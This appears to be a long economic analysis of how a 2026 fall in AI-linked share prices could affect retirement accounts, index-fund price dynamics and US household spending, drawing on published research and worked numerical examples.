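The same fall in American shares would do much less damage to French workers' pensions. France finances most pensions on a pay-as-you-go basis, with the state using today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners. Public transfers make up roughly four-fifths of the income of French people over 65, compared with about two-fifths in the United States, according to the OECD. French households also have around €2 trillion in life-insurance savings contracts, but most of that money is in funds that hold mainly bonds and whose capital the insurer guarantees. An AI crash would affect French pensioners mainly if it led to a recession that reduced the wages from which pension contributions are paid.

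Britain is much closer to the American case. Employers have had to enrol most workers automatically in a workplace pension since 2012, and about nine in ten stay in. A default fund for younger workers might hold 80 percent in shares and follow a world index. If S&P 500 companies make up 60 percent of that index, the eight AI-linked companies account for 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.29, or 13.9 percent, of the fund. That is almost the same as for the American 30-year-old, even though the British fund does not aim to favour American shares.

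Australian employers must pay 12 percent of wages into a retirement fund. The big default options hold about 55 percent in listed shares, but a large part of these are Australian, mostly banks and mining companies. Foreign shares make up 30 percent of the fund and large US companies make up 70 percent of those, which puts the exposure to AI companies at about 6 percent of the fund. But many Australian funds keep the same mix at every age. A 35 percent fall in all shares would take about 19 percent off the account of a 64-year-old in one of these funds, slightly more than the 18 percent an American of that age would lose.

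### Why a fall near retirement does more harm

Suppose a worker puts $5,400 into shares at the start of every year from age 30 to 64 ($450 a month, as in the example of the 401(k) worker). Shares return 6 percent a year, except for one year in which they lose 35 percent, after which returns go back to 6 percent with no extra rebound. Without the bad year, the worker would have about $638,000 at 65. With it, the worker would have $622,000 if it comes at age 30, $513,000 if it comes at 39, and $391,000 if it comes at 64.

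The same percentage fall affects one contribution at age 30 but thirty-five years of contributions at 64, which is why the glide path moves savings out of shares as retirement approaches. With 52 percent in shares at 64, the loss that year would be about half as large as with everything in shares.

Retirees who have begun withdrawing their savings also face what financial planners call sequence-of-returns or order-of-returns risk. If they have to sell shares at low prices to pay the bills, they have fewer left to gain from later growth, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explained in the week after the November fall.

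Take a retiree with $500,000 in shares who withdraws $25,000 at the start of each year. Again the return is 6 percent in every year but one, when it is minus 35 percent. After 20 years, this much is left:

| Year of the 35 percent fall | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|
| First year of retirement | $39,500 |
| Tenth year | $250,400 |
| Twentieth year | $385,600 |

Without withdrawals, the account would end at $983,000 in all three cases, because the order in which the returns are multiplied doesn't change the result. Early losses do more harm than later ones only when the saver is also selling regularly.

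Financial advisers often recommend keeping a few years of spending outside shares. Pawan Jain, a finance professor, gave much the same advice in The Conversation's *How to protect your retirement savings if the AI boom fizzles* (2026). Suppose the retiree in the example starts with five years of withdrawals ($125,000) in cash that earns nothing, and spends it before selling any of the other $375,000, which is in shares. If the fall comes in the first year, the retiree has $120,700 left after 20 years, instead of $39,500 with everything in shares. If no fall comes, the retiree ends up about $43,000 worse off than with everything in shares. That seems a fair price for someone with no other income, but many retirees also have Social Security, the US public pension, which does not depend on share prices.

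### What savers did after 2000 and 2008

Research on the last two big share price crashes found much smaller effects than the years of extra work that newspapers tend to predict for older people when prices collapse.

The S&P 500 fell by 49 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Coile and Levine (2006), in *Bulls, Bears, and Retirement Behavior*, found no evidence that share prices drove changes in retirement during the boom or the crash. Few older households owned enough shares for prices to have that effect. Coronado and Perozek (2003) found that people who owned shares before the boom retired about seven months earlier than others. The two results are compatible, because an effect on shareholders can be too small to detect in the whole population.

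Gustman, Steinmeier and Tabatabai (2010) used a large survey of older Americans and a model of retirement decisions to estimate that the 2008 crash would lead people aged 53 to 58 in 2006 to postpone retirement by 1.5 months on average. This group had only 15.2 percent of its wealth in shares. Social Security made up over a quarter of its wealth, and defined-benefit plans made up 65 percent of its workplace pension wealth.

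That last figure is a good reason not to apply the estimate directly to 2026. Private employers have largely moved to defined-contribution plans since then, and people now in their late fifties have spent more of their careers in them, so their retirement dates are probably more sensitive to share prices. But even if the effect were three times as large, the average delay would be under five months. It could be much longer for people with a large 401(k) and little else.

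Coile and Levine returned to the question in *The Market Crash and Mass Layoffs* (2009), using 30 years of employment data. They found that workers aged 62 to 69 do retire later when shares have done badly over a long period, especially if they are well educated. They also found that high unemployment makes people of that age retire earlier, because those who lose their jobs often can't find new ones. For the recession that followed the 2008 crash, they predicted that unemployment would push almost 50 percent more people into retirement than market losses would keep at work.

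Most savers kept contributing. Surveys by the Investment Company Institute, the trade association of US fund companies, found that fewer than one in twenty stopped contributing in 2008, and about as few took money out. In 2022, the most recent bad year for shares, Vanguard's savers contributed 7.3 percent of their wages on average, compared with 7.4 percent the year before. It is too early to know whether savers behaved differently in the autumn of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that 96 percent of Fidelity's savers kept or raised their savings rate in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the market peaked.

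Retirement accounts can recover sooner than share prices because dividends and new contributions add to them. The S&P 500 did not return to its March 2000 level until May 2007. It fell below that level again in the next crash and did not rise above it for good until 2013. Jack VanDerhei of the Employee Benefit Research Institute estimated in 2009 that long-serving workers would typically need nearly two years to regain their pre-2008 401(k) balances if shares returned 5 percent a year. If shares returned nothing, the worst-hit tenth of workers would need nine or ten years.

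The average retirement account balance at Vanguard fell from $141,542 at the end of 2021 to $112,572 a year later. It passed its 2021 level in 2024, or in 2025 after adjusting for inflation. But the average does not follow the same people, because workers join and leave each year. Balances also include new contributions, so they can recover while the investments people already held are still below their old value.

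### Do most workers have time to recover?

Most people with a 401(k) have decades before they need the money. The median Vanguard saver is 43, more than 20 years from retirement. A young worker can even gain from a crash. If prices fell by 35 percent, stayed there for five years and then returned to their old level, the $27,000 that the worker in the example paid in during those years would buy shares later worth about $41,500.

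Most of the money belongs to older people, who have less time to recover from a fall. The average Fidelity saver with at least $1 million in a 401(k) is 58, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group in the country, partly because of share gains, while the youngest families have become poorer since 2022, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Older people would therefore bear most of the dollar losses if AI shares fell. Many of them are rich enough to cope, and those in real difficulty would be people near retirement with a mid-sized account and few other savings.

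The reply also assumes that the worker keeps the job and leaves the account alone. About a quarter of Vanguard's savers in 2025 had left their employer that year or earlier and could take their money out. Of these, 17 percent took cash, or about 4 percent of all savers. They took only 3 percent of the money available, so most of their accounts must have been small.

Cashing out after a crash makes a saver's loss permanent. Suppose a 30-year-old's $10,000 in a target-date fund falls 31.5 percent to $6,850, and the saver then loses their job. Cashing out would leave about $5,300 after income tax at 12 percent and the usual 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal. The $6,850 would have grown to more than $52,000 by age 65 if it had stayed in the account and earned 6 percent a year.

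Tax records suggest that such withdrawals are common when people run into trouble. Argento, Bryant and Sabelhaus (2015), in *Early Withdrawals from Retirement Accounts During the Great Recession*, found that early withdrawals increased after 2007 and were closely linked to drops in income and changes in marital status. People with low incomes were more likely to suffer these shocks and more likely to withdraw money when they did. Some savers show signs of strain even without a crash. The proportion of Vanguard's savers who made a hardship withdrawal, which plans allow for urgent needs, rose from 2 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in 2025, though Vanguard attributes part of the rise to easier procedures and rule changes.

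An older worker who loses a job has less time to make up the lost income. Someone who cannot find another job at 62 may have to start drawing Social Security then. For people born in 1960 or later, this makes the monthly benefit 30 percent lower for life than if they had waited until 67. They may also have to sell shares from their 401(k) while prices are low, as in the example of the retiree whose bad year came first.

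Few people suffered both losses in the last big crash. Gustman, Steinmeier and Tabatabai returned to the group they had studied and found that very few of its members had gone through several such setbacks by 2010, and that its retirement pattern looked much like that of earlier generations. Those workers had more protection from defined-benefit plans than their successors do, but the finding still suggests that even a severe fall would ruin the retirement plans of only a fairly small minority. The size of that minority would depend mostly on how many people lost their jobs.

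## Whether index funds and automatic saving enlarge price swings

Much of the money people contribute to retirement accounts buys shares through index funds, whatever the price, and most savers kept contributing when share prices fell in 2008 and 2022. Critics of index funds suspect that this automatic buying inflates share prices, especially those of the largest companies, and makes later falls worse.

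In the simplest case, new money in index funds has little effect on share prices, either relative to one another or overall. Suppose savers put new money equal to 0.1 percent of the market's value into a fund that follows the whole market. The fund buys 0.1 percent of Nvidia, 0.1 percent of General Mills and 0.1 percent of every other company. It spends far more on Nvidia than on General Mills, but Nvidia's shares are also worth far more in total. If the owners of every company are equally willing to sell, no share price rises relative to the others. In textbook models the general level of prices hardly moves either, because a share is worth the profits it will pay out, and those do not depend on who owns it. Other investors would sell to the fund as soon as its buying pushed prices above that value.

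### What one dollar of inflow does to the whole market

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) contradicts the textbook view of the overall level of share prices. It estimates that moving one dollar from bonds to shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. The paper calls this the inelastic markets hypothesis because it implies that investors' demand for shares responds only weakly to price.

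Their basic model has a fund that must keep 80 percent of its money in shares and the rest in bonds. Suppose such funds own the whole stock market, and savers bring in enough new money for the funds to spend one more dollar on shares. Nobody else has shares to sell, so the price rises until the market is worth a dollar more. The funds are now a dollar richer and must put 80 cents of that into shares, which pushes the price up again, and the next round adds 64 cents. Together, the rounds raise the market's value by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = $5.

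In general, the rise in market value per dollar of inflow, called the multiplier, is

M = 1 / (1 − θ + κδ)

where θ is the part of the fund in shares, κ measures how strongly the manager buys more when shares promise higher returns, and δ is the yearly dividend as a fraction of the share price. An S&P 500 fund has a θ of 1 and a κ of 0, so it does nothing to hold prices back. With many kinds of investor, the denominator is an average across all of them, weighted by the shares they hold.

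Hedge funds could sell when prices rise too far, but they hold less than 5 percent of the market and sold shares during the 2008 crisis. When Gabaix and Koijen asked economists how much a $1 billion purchase would add to the market's value, the median answer was zero.

The multiplier is hard to measure because good news makes investors want more shares and raises prices at the same time. Gabaix and Koijen therefore looked for purchases unrelated to general news. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2018 on the shareholdings of about a dozen groups, such as households, pension funds and insurers. For each quarter, they took the size-weighted average change in the groups' demand and subtracted the simple average. If every group wants 1 percent more shares, both averages are 1 percent and the difference is zero. If only one of three groups wants 1 percent more, and that group owns 60 percent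 of the market, the averages are 0.6 and 0.33 percent, and the difference is 0.27 percentage points. Gabaix and Koijen compared this difference, which reflects decisions peculiar to the largest investors, with the market's return.

The main estimates were 7.1 and 5.3, depending on how many common influences were removed first. Other checks gave estimates between 3.5 and 8. The method fails if it misses an influence that affects large investors more than small ones.

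Later estimates of the multiplier using the same approach vary widely. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, extended the data to the end of 2025 and got 4.46 with all twelve investor groups, but a statistical test rejected the assumption that the groups respond alike. With only the six largest groups, which own over 97 percent of the shares, the test did not reject the assumption and the multiplier was 9.42. Gabaix and Koijen's procedure gave a negative multiplier for those six, which makes no economic sense. The estimate in *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023), which allows for differences between investors, implies a multiplier of 20.

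Hartzmark and Solomon (2025), in *Market-Wide Predictable Price Pressure*, used dividend payments to measure how much buying alone raises share prices. Companies announce dividends weeks before paying them, so the payment brings no news, but many shareholders use the cash to buy more shares. The market returned 0.08 percent on average on days with high payments and 0.02 percent on days with low ones, according to Chicago Booth's *Who Is Driving Stock Prices?*. Hartzmark and Solomon estimated a multiplier of 1.9, meaning that each dollar of buying raises the market's total value by about $1.90.

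| Source | Evidence | Added market value per dollar of inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models, as calculated by Gabaix and Koijen | Theory | $0.05 to $0.10 |
| Hartzmark and Solomon | Dividend payments | $1.90 |
| Hahn and colleagues, twelve groups | Shareholdings, 1988–2025 | $4.46 |
| Gabaix and Koijen | Shareholdings, 1993–2018 | $5.30 to $7.10 |
| Hahn and colleagues, six largest groups | Shareholdings, 1988–2025 | $9.42 |
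| *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* | Shareholdings | $20 |

*How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2025) disputes what economists infer from such numbers. Suppose the Federal Reserve credibly promises to keep the price of an asset 1 percent higher for a year. The price jumps at once, but investors have no reason to sell, because their expected return over the next few months is unchanged. A researcher who saw the higher price and the unchanged holdings would conclude that investors ignore prices, yet the same investors would sell in huge amounts just before the year ended. A large multiplier can therefore arise even when investors respond strongly to prices. The paper suggests that a permanent purchase could plausibly have a multiplier of about 2 without the rigid rules in Gabaix and Koijen's model.

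This objection weakens the theory of rigid investors more than it weakens the claim that lasting inflows raise prices. A multiplier of around 2 seems the safest estimate because the dividend study has the cleanest design, but 5 remains possible.

If each dollar paid in adds $2 to $5 to the market's value, the $450 that the worker in the earlier example and the employer pay in each month would add $900 to $2,250. A payment that arrives every month raises prices but doesn't make them swing more. Swings grow when inflows suddenly change, or when funds that do not trade against price changes hold more of the market.

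### Why the largest companies may gain most

Index funds may also change relative prices. According to *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025), money flowing into index funds raises the share prices of the largest companies by a greater percentage than those of other companies, mainly because the largest companies' shareholders are less willing to sell than the simple case assumes.

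Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion after its rebound on 23 November. If index funds receive an inflow equal to 0.1 percent of the market's value, they must buy $4 billion of Nvidia shares, but only $10 million of shares in a company worth $10 billion. Investors who sell them the Nvidia shares take a $4 billion risk that Nvidia will outperform the market. Investors can spread small risks of this kind across hundreds of companies, but they cannot spread a large risk from a single company, so they sell Nvidia shares only at a higher price.

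The effect is strongest for large companies that are already popular with "noise traders", people who buy for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. As such a company's share price rises, betting against it becomes riskier, which discourages the investors who would normally correct an excessive price. According to the paper, the whole market can rise even if savers invest no new money and only switch from funds that pick shares to index funds.

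A study reported in Investment News NZ's *Index weight gain flows to fat cat companies study finds* tested the theory on flows into S&P 500 index funds over the 25 years to the end of 2020. In quarters with high inflows, the largest companies did better than the index, and the index became more concentrated. Afterwards, company-specific share-price volatility rose twice as much for large companies as for small ones. Large companies also gained more than small ones when they joined the index.

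The pattern in high-inflow quarters might partly arise because savers put more into S&P 500 funds after seeing the largest companies do well. It is harder to explain the price gains when companies join the index this way. Still, the data end before the AI boom, and the largest companies' profits have grown roughly in line with their index weights. The theory could explain why a large, popular company might become somewhat overpriced, but it does not show that index funds created most of Nvidia's value.

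Index funds held 0.44 percent of the US stock market in 1993 and 16 percent in 2021, according to slides by Jiang and colleagues. In the traditional view, this growth should not matter much, because the remaining share pickers should trade harder on mispriced shares when others switch to index funds. Stockholm School of Economics' *Passive investing is reshaping the stock market* compares mispriced shares to $20 bills on the floor, which someone else will pick up if one person stops looking for them.

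When some investors move into index funds and stop responding to prices, others respond more strongly, but Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) found in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* that this makes up for only two-thirds of the lost response. They used the portfolios of US institutional investors to estimate how strongly each responds to prices, and how that response changes with the behaviour of the investors around it.

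Active investors fell from 78 percent of the market in 2000 to 55 percent in 2019, according to Bank of America figures in UCLA Anderson Review's *As Passive Investing Spreads, Overall Market Becomes Less Competitive*. By a rough calculation, if all of them had responded equally to prices and nobody had reacted to the change, the market's response to prices would have weakened by 29 percent. If investors' reactions made up two-thirds of that loss, the response would weaken by about 10 percent, and a given amount of selling in one company's shares would move the price about 11 percent further. With Jiang and colleagues' figures for index funds alone, the result is 5 or 6 percent. That may be too low, because index funds are only the "tip of the iceberg" of passive investing, according to Huebner (2024) in *The Rise of Passive Investing*.

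On this estimate, selling that would once have pushed a share down by 10 percent now pushes it down by 10.5 to 11 percent. This modest increase applies only to falls caused by selling pressure, not to those that happen because a company will earn less. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' objection may also apply to this estimate, since it too infers how investors respond to prices from their holdings. When they applied a widely used method of this type without restricting the estimates to plausible values, about half had the wrong sign.

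### How target-date funds push the other way

Target-date funds buy shares after prices fall and sell them after prices rise, because they have to keep a set proportion of their money in shares. Suppose a 64-year-old has $100,000 in a fund that is 52 percent shares and 48 percent bonds, and share prices fall by 12 percent while bonds keep their value. The shares are now worth $45,760 and the whole account $93,760. Getting back to 52 percent requires $48,755 in shares, so the manager sells $2,995 of bonds and buys shares with the money. If share prices had risen by 12 percent instead, the manager would have sold $2,995 of shares.

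The size of the purchase is

θ × (1 − θ) × (bond return − share return) × account value

and a negative result means a sale. A 30-year-old's fund with 90 percent in shares buys only $1,080 per $100,000 after the same fall, and a fund wholly in shares buys nothing. Purchases also shrink when bonds lose value along with shares, as they did in 2022.

Many savers who choose their own funds buy share funds after a strong market, as NBER's *Target Date Funds and Stock Market Dynamics* notes. Parker, Schoar and Sun (2023), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, studied what happened as retirement savers switched to target-date funds, which sell shares after a strong market. The target-date funds' trades steadied the flow of money into the share funds they own. When the market did well, the companies whose shares they held most heavily had lower returns than they otherwise would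 have had, as the theory predicts if the funds' selling holds prices down. Parker and colleagues think further growth in target-date funds may reduce market volatility. Parker and Sun (2023), in *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers*, later examined the same behaviour in the pandemic crash.

This can be consistent with Gabaix and Koijen's model, even though that model attributes large price swings to funds that keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. A fund that keeps 52 percent in shares buys about 0.48 percent more shares when prices fall by 1 percent, and one that keeps 90 percent in shares buys about 0.1 percent more. Both buy more than an S&P 500 fund, which does not react to the fall, but far less than investors in textbook models would.

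The combined effect is probably small. Suppose target-date funds hold $5 trillion, three-quarters of it in shares. After a 12 percent fall in share prices, they would buy about $113 billion of shares to restore that proportion, or 0.15 percent of the $74 trillion that American households own. If each dollar of buying raises the market's total value by $2 to $5, this would reduce the fall by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

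Rebalancing also does little to support the shares that have fallen. Suppose the eight largest AI-linked companies lose 35 percent and all other prices stay the same. The 64-year-old loses about $2,750, and the manager buys about $1,320 of shares to bring stocks back to 52 percent of the portfolio. But if the manager spreads that money across all the shares the fund holds, only about $140 goes to the eight companies.

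### How newly listed giants enter an index

Index funds also buy shares automatically when a company joins their index. S&P Dow Jones Indices has traditionally admitted a company to the S&P 500 only if it is profitable and has traded on an exchange for at least a year. Under those rules, Anthropic would have to wait until at least November 2027. Some other index providers have "fast-entry" rules for very large companies. MSCI, which runs the most widely used world indices, has long been able to add such companies after ten days of trading.

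The amount index funds must buy depends on how many shares the public can trade. Anthropic's $81.34 billion IPO covered just under 6 percent of the company. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $50 trillion on 20 November, judging by Nvidia's value and index weight. If the index counted only the shares sold in the IPO, Anthropic's weight at the offer price would be 0.16 percent, and about 70 cents of the worker's monthly $450 would go into it. If the public could trade all its shares, the weight would be 2.8 percent and the monthly amount would be $12. Early investors and staff usually cannot sell for some months after an IPO. As these restrictions end, the weight rises and index funds have to buy more.

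With few shares available to trade, index funds could push up the price when they first buy. If they needed 16 percent of the tradable shares, the same proportion as they held of the US market in 2021, they would have to buy $13 billion worth. Most estimates that Gabaix and Koijen collected suggest that buying 1 percent of a single company raises its price by roughly 1 percent. At that rate, buying 16 percent of the tradable shares would raise the price by about 16 percent, though the estimates are based on much smaller purchases.

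Other traders also know the entry date, so they can buy beforehand and sell to the funds on the day. Trading often jumps on such days, as it did when the drinks-cooler maker Yeti moved between two Russell indices in June 2021. The price gain on joining the S&P 500 may have disappeared, according to recent research cited by van Binsbergen and colleagues. But when a company moves up from an index of smaller companies, the funds that follow that index must sell its shares. A newly listed giant may have no such sellers, so past additions are an uncertain guide to what would happen with SpaceX or Anthropic.

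For savers, when a fund buys a stock matters more than the fact that it has to buy. A fund that bought SpaceX after its steep rise in the first three days of trading would have been down about a third on that purchase a month later. If SpaceX made up 1 percent of the fund, the saver's whole account would have lost about 0.3 percent. Waiting a year to buy avoids this kind of loss, but savers miss the gains if the company does well in its first year.

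### What savers did in 2026

Retirement savers made few changes before share prices fell in the autumn. Fidelity (2026) reported that 18 percent of savers in its 401(k) plans raised their saving rate in the first quarter, largely through automatic increases, and only 5.7 percent changed their mix of investments. It also reported that contributions averaged a record 14.4 percent of pay in the second quarter, with 9.6 points from workers and 4.8 from employers.

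Almazora (2026) wrote in *Fidelity Q3 data* that savers seemed to stay calm during the third quarter's turbulence in AI-linked shares. The average balance fell 1 percent in individual retirement accounts, which people open themselves, and 2 percent in 403(b) accounts, the equivalent of a 401(k) at schools and non-profit employers, according to International Business Times' *Americans' 401(k) Balances Fall As Retirement Loans Rise* (2026). The number of Fidelity savers with at least $1 million in a 401(k) fell about 2 percent from its June record of 769,000 but was still 15 percent higher than a year earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

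That quarter, 96 percent of Fidelity savers kept or raised their saving rate. This includes everyone who did nothing, so the figure shows inertia at least as much as confidence. But inertia is what matters for prices, and savers who rarely touch their accounts in ordinary times probably did not sell in large numbers in November.

Past flows also suggest that sales by any one group of investors explain only a small part of the November fall. With a multiplier of 5, investors would have to pull out 2.3 percent of the market's value to cause a fall of 11.6 percent. With a multiplier of 2, they would have to pull out almost 6 percent. Flows between the main groups of investors averaged at most 0.5 percent of the market during the crashes of 2000–2002 and 2008, according to Gabaix and Koijen. Flows of that size would account for a fall of 1 to 2.5 percent. The rest could happen with little money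 moving between groups, because prices also drop when nearly all investors decide at once that shares are worth less.

Automatic contributions give the market a steady inflow in such weeks, but only while contributors keep their jobs. If one contributor in twenty lost their job and the rest kept contributing the same amount, the inflow would shrink by about 5 percent, probably when share prices were already low.

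## How changes in share wealth alter household spending

Workers who keep their jobs and pay through a crash may still spend less because their shares are worth less. Economists call the combined result of such reactions to changes in wealth the wealth effect. They measure it as the change in yearly spending for each one-dollar change in wealth (the "marginal propensity to consume" out of wealth). Most estimates for shares lie between 1 and 5 cents.

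### Why people spend less when shares fall

In the standard theory, people add up everything they own and expect to earn, and spread it over the rest of their lives. Take a couple who lose $50,000 in a crash, expect to live another 25 years and don't think the money will come back. Ignoring interest, they have to spend $2,000 a year less, or 4 cents for each dollar lost. If their savings would have earned 3 percent a year above inflation, they lose that income too, and the cut rises to about 5.7 cents. At the same return, a 30-year-old who can spread the loss over 55 years needs to cut only 3.7 cents.

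Many households also keep savings in case someone loses a job or falls ill. A family whose savings have shrunk may cut back sharply for a year or two to rebuild them, so its spending in the first year can fall by far more than 4 cents for each dollar lost. Wealth also affects borrowing, because some investors borrow against their shares and lenders offer better terms to people with more assets.

Share prices also have a looser link to spending through confidence. People may take falling prices as a sign that a recession is coming and spend less, even if they own no shares. In the 1990s, consumer sentiment moved with share prices about as closely among people without shares as among shareholders. This is not strictly a wealth effect, because it can happen without anyone losing wealth.

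Household spending may respond less to share prices when the shares are in a 401(k). Early withdrawals are taxed and penalized, so few people treat the balance as money they could spend this year. Even later, the government will take part of the balance in tax when they withdraw it. Many savers also rarely look at their accounts.

Workers can respond to changes in the value of their 401(k) without withdrawing money, by changing how much they contribute and so how much they have left to spend. Someone who contributes $300 a month could raise that to $350 after a bad year in the market, or cut it to $250 after a good one. Retired people can usually withdraw as they like. In theory, 401(k) savers could therefore respond almost as strongly as other investors, but whether they do has to be tested with data.

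### What each cent is worth

American households held about $74 trillion of shares in mid-2026, so a fall of 13.5 percent would cost them $10 trillion. They spend about $22 trillion a year. The effect of such a loss on spending depends heavily on the response:

| Response per dollar lost | Fall in yearly spending | Share of all consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $100 billion | 0.5 percent |
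| 3 cents | $300 billion | 1.4 percent |
| 5 cents | $500 billion | 2.3 percent |

Consumer spending grew by 2.1 percent after inflation in 2025. If households cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lost, the cut would cancel more than a year of growth at that rate. If they cut it by 1 cent, it would cancel about a fifth of a year's growth, and forecasters might struggle to see it in the data. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, base their projections for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta on the same inputs: household wealth, the part of it held in shares, and the spending response per dollar.

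### Estimates from national totals

One way to estimate the response is to compare total spending with total wealth over several decades. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, did this at the Federal Reserve with a simple equation:

C = α(Y − T) + βW + T + ε

C is household spending after inflation, Y is disposable income, T is government transfers such as pensions and benefits, W is household wealth, and ε is whatever the equation misses. The equation assumes that households spend all their transfers. They spend a fraction α of their other income, and β is the response per dollar of wealth. All these totals grow as the economy grows, which could make unrelated things look connected, so the researchers divided everything by Y − T before estimating:

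(C − T) / (Y − T) = α + β × W / (Y − T) + error

Beach and colleagues found that from 1964 to 2011, households spent 65 cents of each extra dollar of income and 3.5 cents for each extra dollar of wealth. From 2012 to 2019, Americans spent about 4.5 percent less than the equation fitted to those earlier years predicted. When the researchers let the response to wealth change in 2012, they estimated it at 3.3 cents per dollar before that year and 2.7 cents after it.

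The researchers attribute the drop to a shift of wealth towards people who spend less of it. They estimated that the fifth of households with the highest incomes spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. If the top fifth hold 72 percent of all wealth, the average weighted by wealth is 2.7 cents. The top fifth's share has risen by about 10 percentage points since 1989. A shift of that size lowers the average by 0.67 cents, which is close to the drop the researchers set out to explain.

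The figure of 2.7 cents covers every kind of wealth, including houses, bank deposits and pensions. Beach and colleagues also estimated each type separately and found just over 5 cents for housing but only slightly more than 1 cent for shares, including those in 401(k)s and similar plans. Who owns the shares explains almost half of this gap. If the top fifth own 85 percent of them, the responses of the two income groups imply 1.8 cents per dollar of share wealth. A $10 trillion fall in share wealth therefore cuts yearly spending by about $100 billion, $180 billion or $270 billion, depending on the estimate used. The first two figures are more relevant to a crash in AI shares.

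### What thirty years of data can show

The estimate for the two income groups uses 119 quarters of data, but these provide limited evidence because wealth changes slowly and the period from 1989 contains only two long share-price crashes, one after 2000 and one after 2007. Many other things also changed during both crashes. The standard errors are small (0.8 cents for the 7.5-cent estimate), but they are valid only if the equation includes everything important.

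It is also hard to tell rich owners from share owners in such data, because they are mostly the same people. Other households have much of their wealth in their homes. Their 7.5 cents may therefore reflect house prices, and the easy mortgage lending that accompanied them before 2008, more than how these households would react to a fall in their 401(k)s. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, found no significant short-term effect of house prices on spending after accounting for growth in household credit. This suggests that credit may explain a good part of the housing figure.

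The inequality explanation has another weakness. The version of the equation with a break in 2012 and the version with two income groups fit the years from 2012 to 2019 equally well, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points in the ratio of spending to income. The fit alone doesn't establish that inequality caused the decline rather than, say, stricter mortgage lending after the financial crisis. The version with two income groups does support the inequality explanation in one respect, because it reproduces 94 percent of the decline without being given the date of the decline. Beach and colleagues present their work as a simple illustration and don't claim to rule out other causes.

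### How much of the growth in 2025 came from wealth

Bigot and Espic of the Banque de France asked why American consumers kept spending in 2025 despite new tariffs, high inflation and uncertainty about economic policy. Their model has two parts. The first explains quarterly spending growth using growth in income, transfers, household credit and the S&P 500, plus the change in unemployment. The second accounts for spending's tendency to return to its long-term relationship with income and wealth. Following Beach and colleagues, the model treats the wealth of the top fifth separately.

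In a model estimated on data from 1990 to 2019 and then applied to recent years, rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent growth in consumption in 2025, or roughly one percentage point. Some summaries have misreported this as half of all consumption, which would be about $11 trillion. Half of the growth was only about $220 billion.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they concern different things. Beach and colleagues conclude that each dollar change in share or housing wealth now affects spending less than it used to. Bigot and Espic conclude that spending has become more sensitive to financial markets, but their result is about the swings in wealth that actually occur, which have become much larger in dollars.

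The S&P 500 rose about 80 percent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, when American households held $67.8 trillion of shares. If their holdings grew in line with the index, they gained about $30 trillion in three years, or $10 trillion a year. Extra spending of $220 billion is 2.2 cents for each dollar of a $10 trillion gain. That is below the 2.7 cents for all wealth and well above the 1 cent for shares. (The calculation ignores gains on houses, so the true figure for shares would be somewhat lower.)

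The same reasoning applies to falls. In the early 1990s, household wealth was roughly five times yearly disposable income, so with a spending response of 3.3 cents per dollar of wealth, a 10 percent fall in wealth would have reduced spending by 1.7 percent of income. Wealth is now more than seven times income, so even with a response of 2.7 cents, the same percentage fall reduces spending by 2 percent of income.

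Applying the model to 2025 is risky because its data end before the pandemic. The model also shares a problem with the work of Beach and colleagues. Share prices may rise because people expect higher incomes, and the estimated effect of wealth would then include spending that those expectations caused. The estimate of "about half" is best read as a sign that wealth mattered a lot in 2025.

Share prices matter less for household spending in France than in the United States. Shares make up about 15 percent of household wealth in France and nearly 40 percent in the United States, according to Bigot and Espic. A 10 percent fall in all shares would reduce household wealth by about 1.5 percent in France and 4 percent in the United States. The French loss would be smaller in a stock-market crash, because much of the share wealth there consists of owners' stakes in their own unlisted businesses.

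### Would the rich cut back most?

Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, argued in June 2026 that the richest 20 percent of Americans were driving the growth in spending and that they depended on high share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). But estimates by Beach and colleagues suggest that a $10 trillion loss would reduce spending more among the other 80 percent. The top fifth would bear about $8.5 trillion of the loss and cut its spending by $68 billion, or 0.8 cents per dollar lost. Everyone else would lose $1.5 trillion but cut spending by more than $110 billion, or 7.5 cents per dollar lost.

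The second number is probably too high, for the housing reasons. Still, Zandi's argument holds only if rich households change their spending by more than 0.8 cents per dollar of wealth. Studies that follow individual investors suggest that they do.

### Do shares and spending both follow expected income?

Sceptics doubt that share prices cause much spending. Suppose good news about AI makes investors expect higher profits and makes an engineer expect higher pay. Nvidia's shares go up, and the engineer buys a new car. The engineer might own no shares, yet the national totals would show wealth and spending rising together. Beach and colleagues include current income in their equation but not the income people expect to have in five years, so they can't rule out this explanation.

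The bias could go the other way for AI shares, because some workers fear that AI will replace them. News that AI is disappointing could make these workers feel safer in their jobs just as share prices fall. Nobody knows how common this reaction would be.

A better test compares people who face the same economy but whose shares had different returns. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2018) could make this comparison in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* because Sweden had a wealth tax until 2007. To collect it, the tax authority recorded every share and fund each household held outside retirement accounts at the end of each year. The researchers calculated a household's spending as its income minus whatever it saved or used to pay off debt.

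To account for expected income, they left out shares in the industry where a member of the household worked, since these could rise along with that person's pay prospects. In a further check, they compared people with the same employer. They also looked at the yearly change in each household's spending, which removes lasting differences between careful people and spendthrifts.

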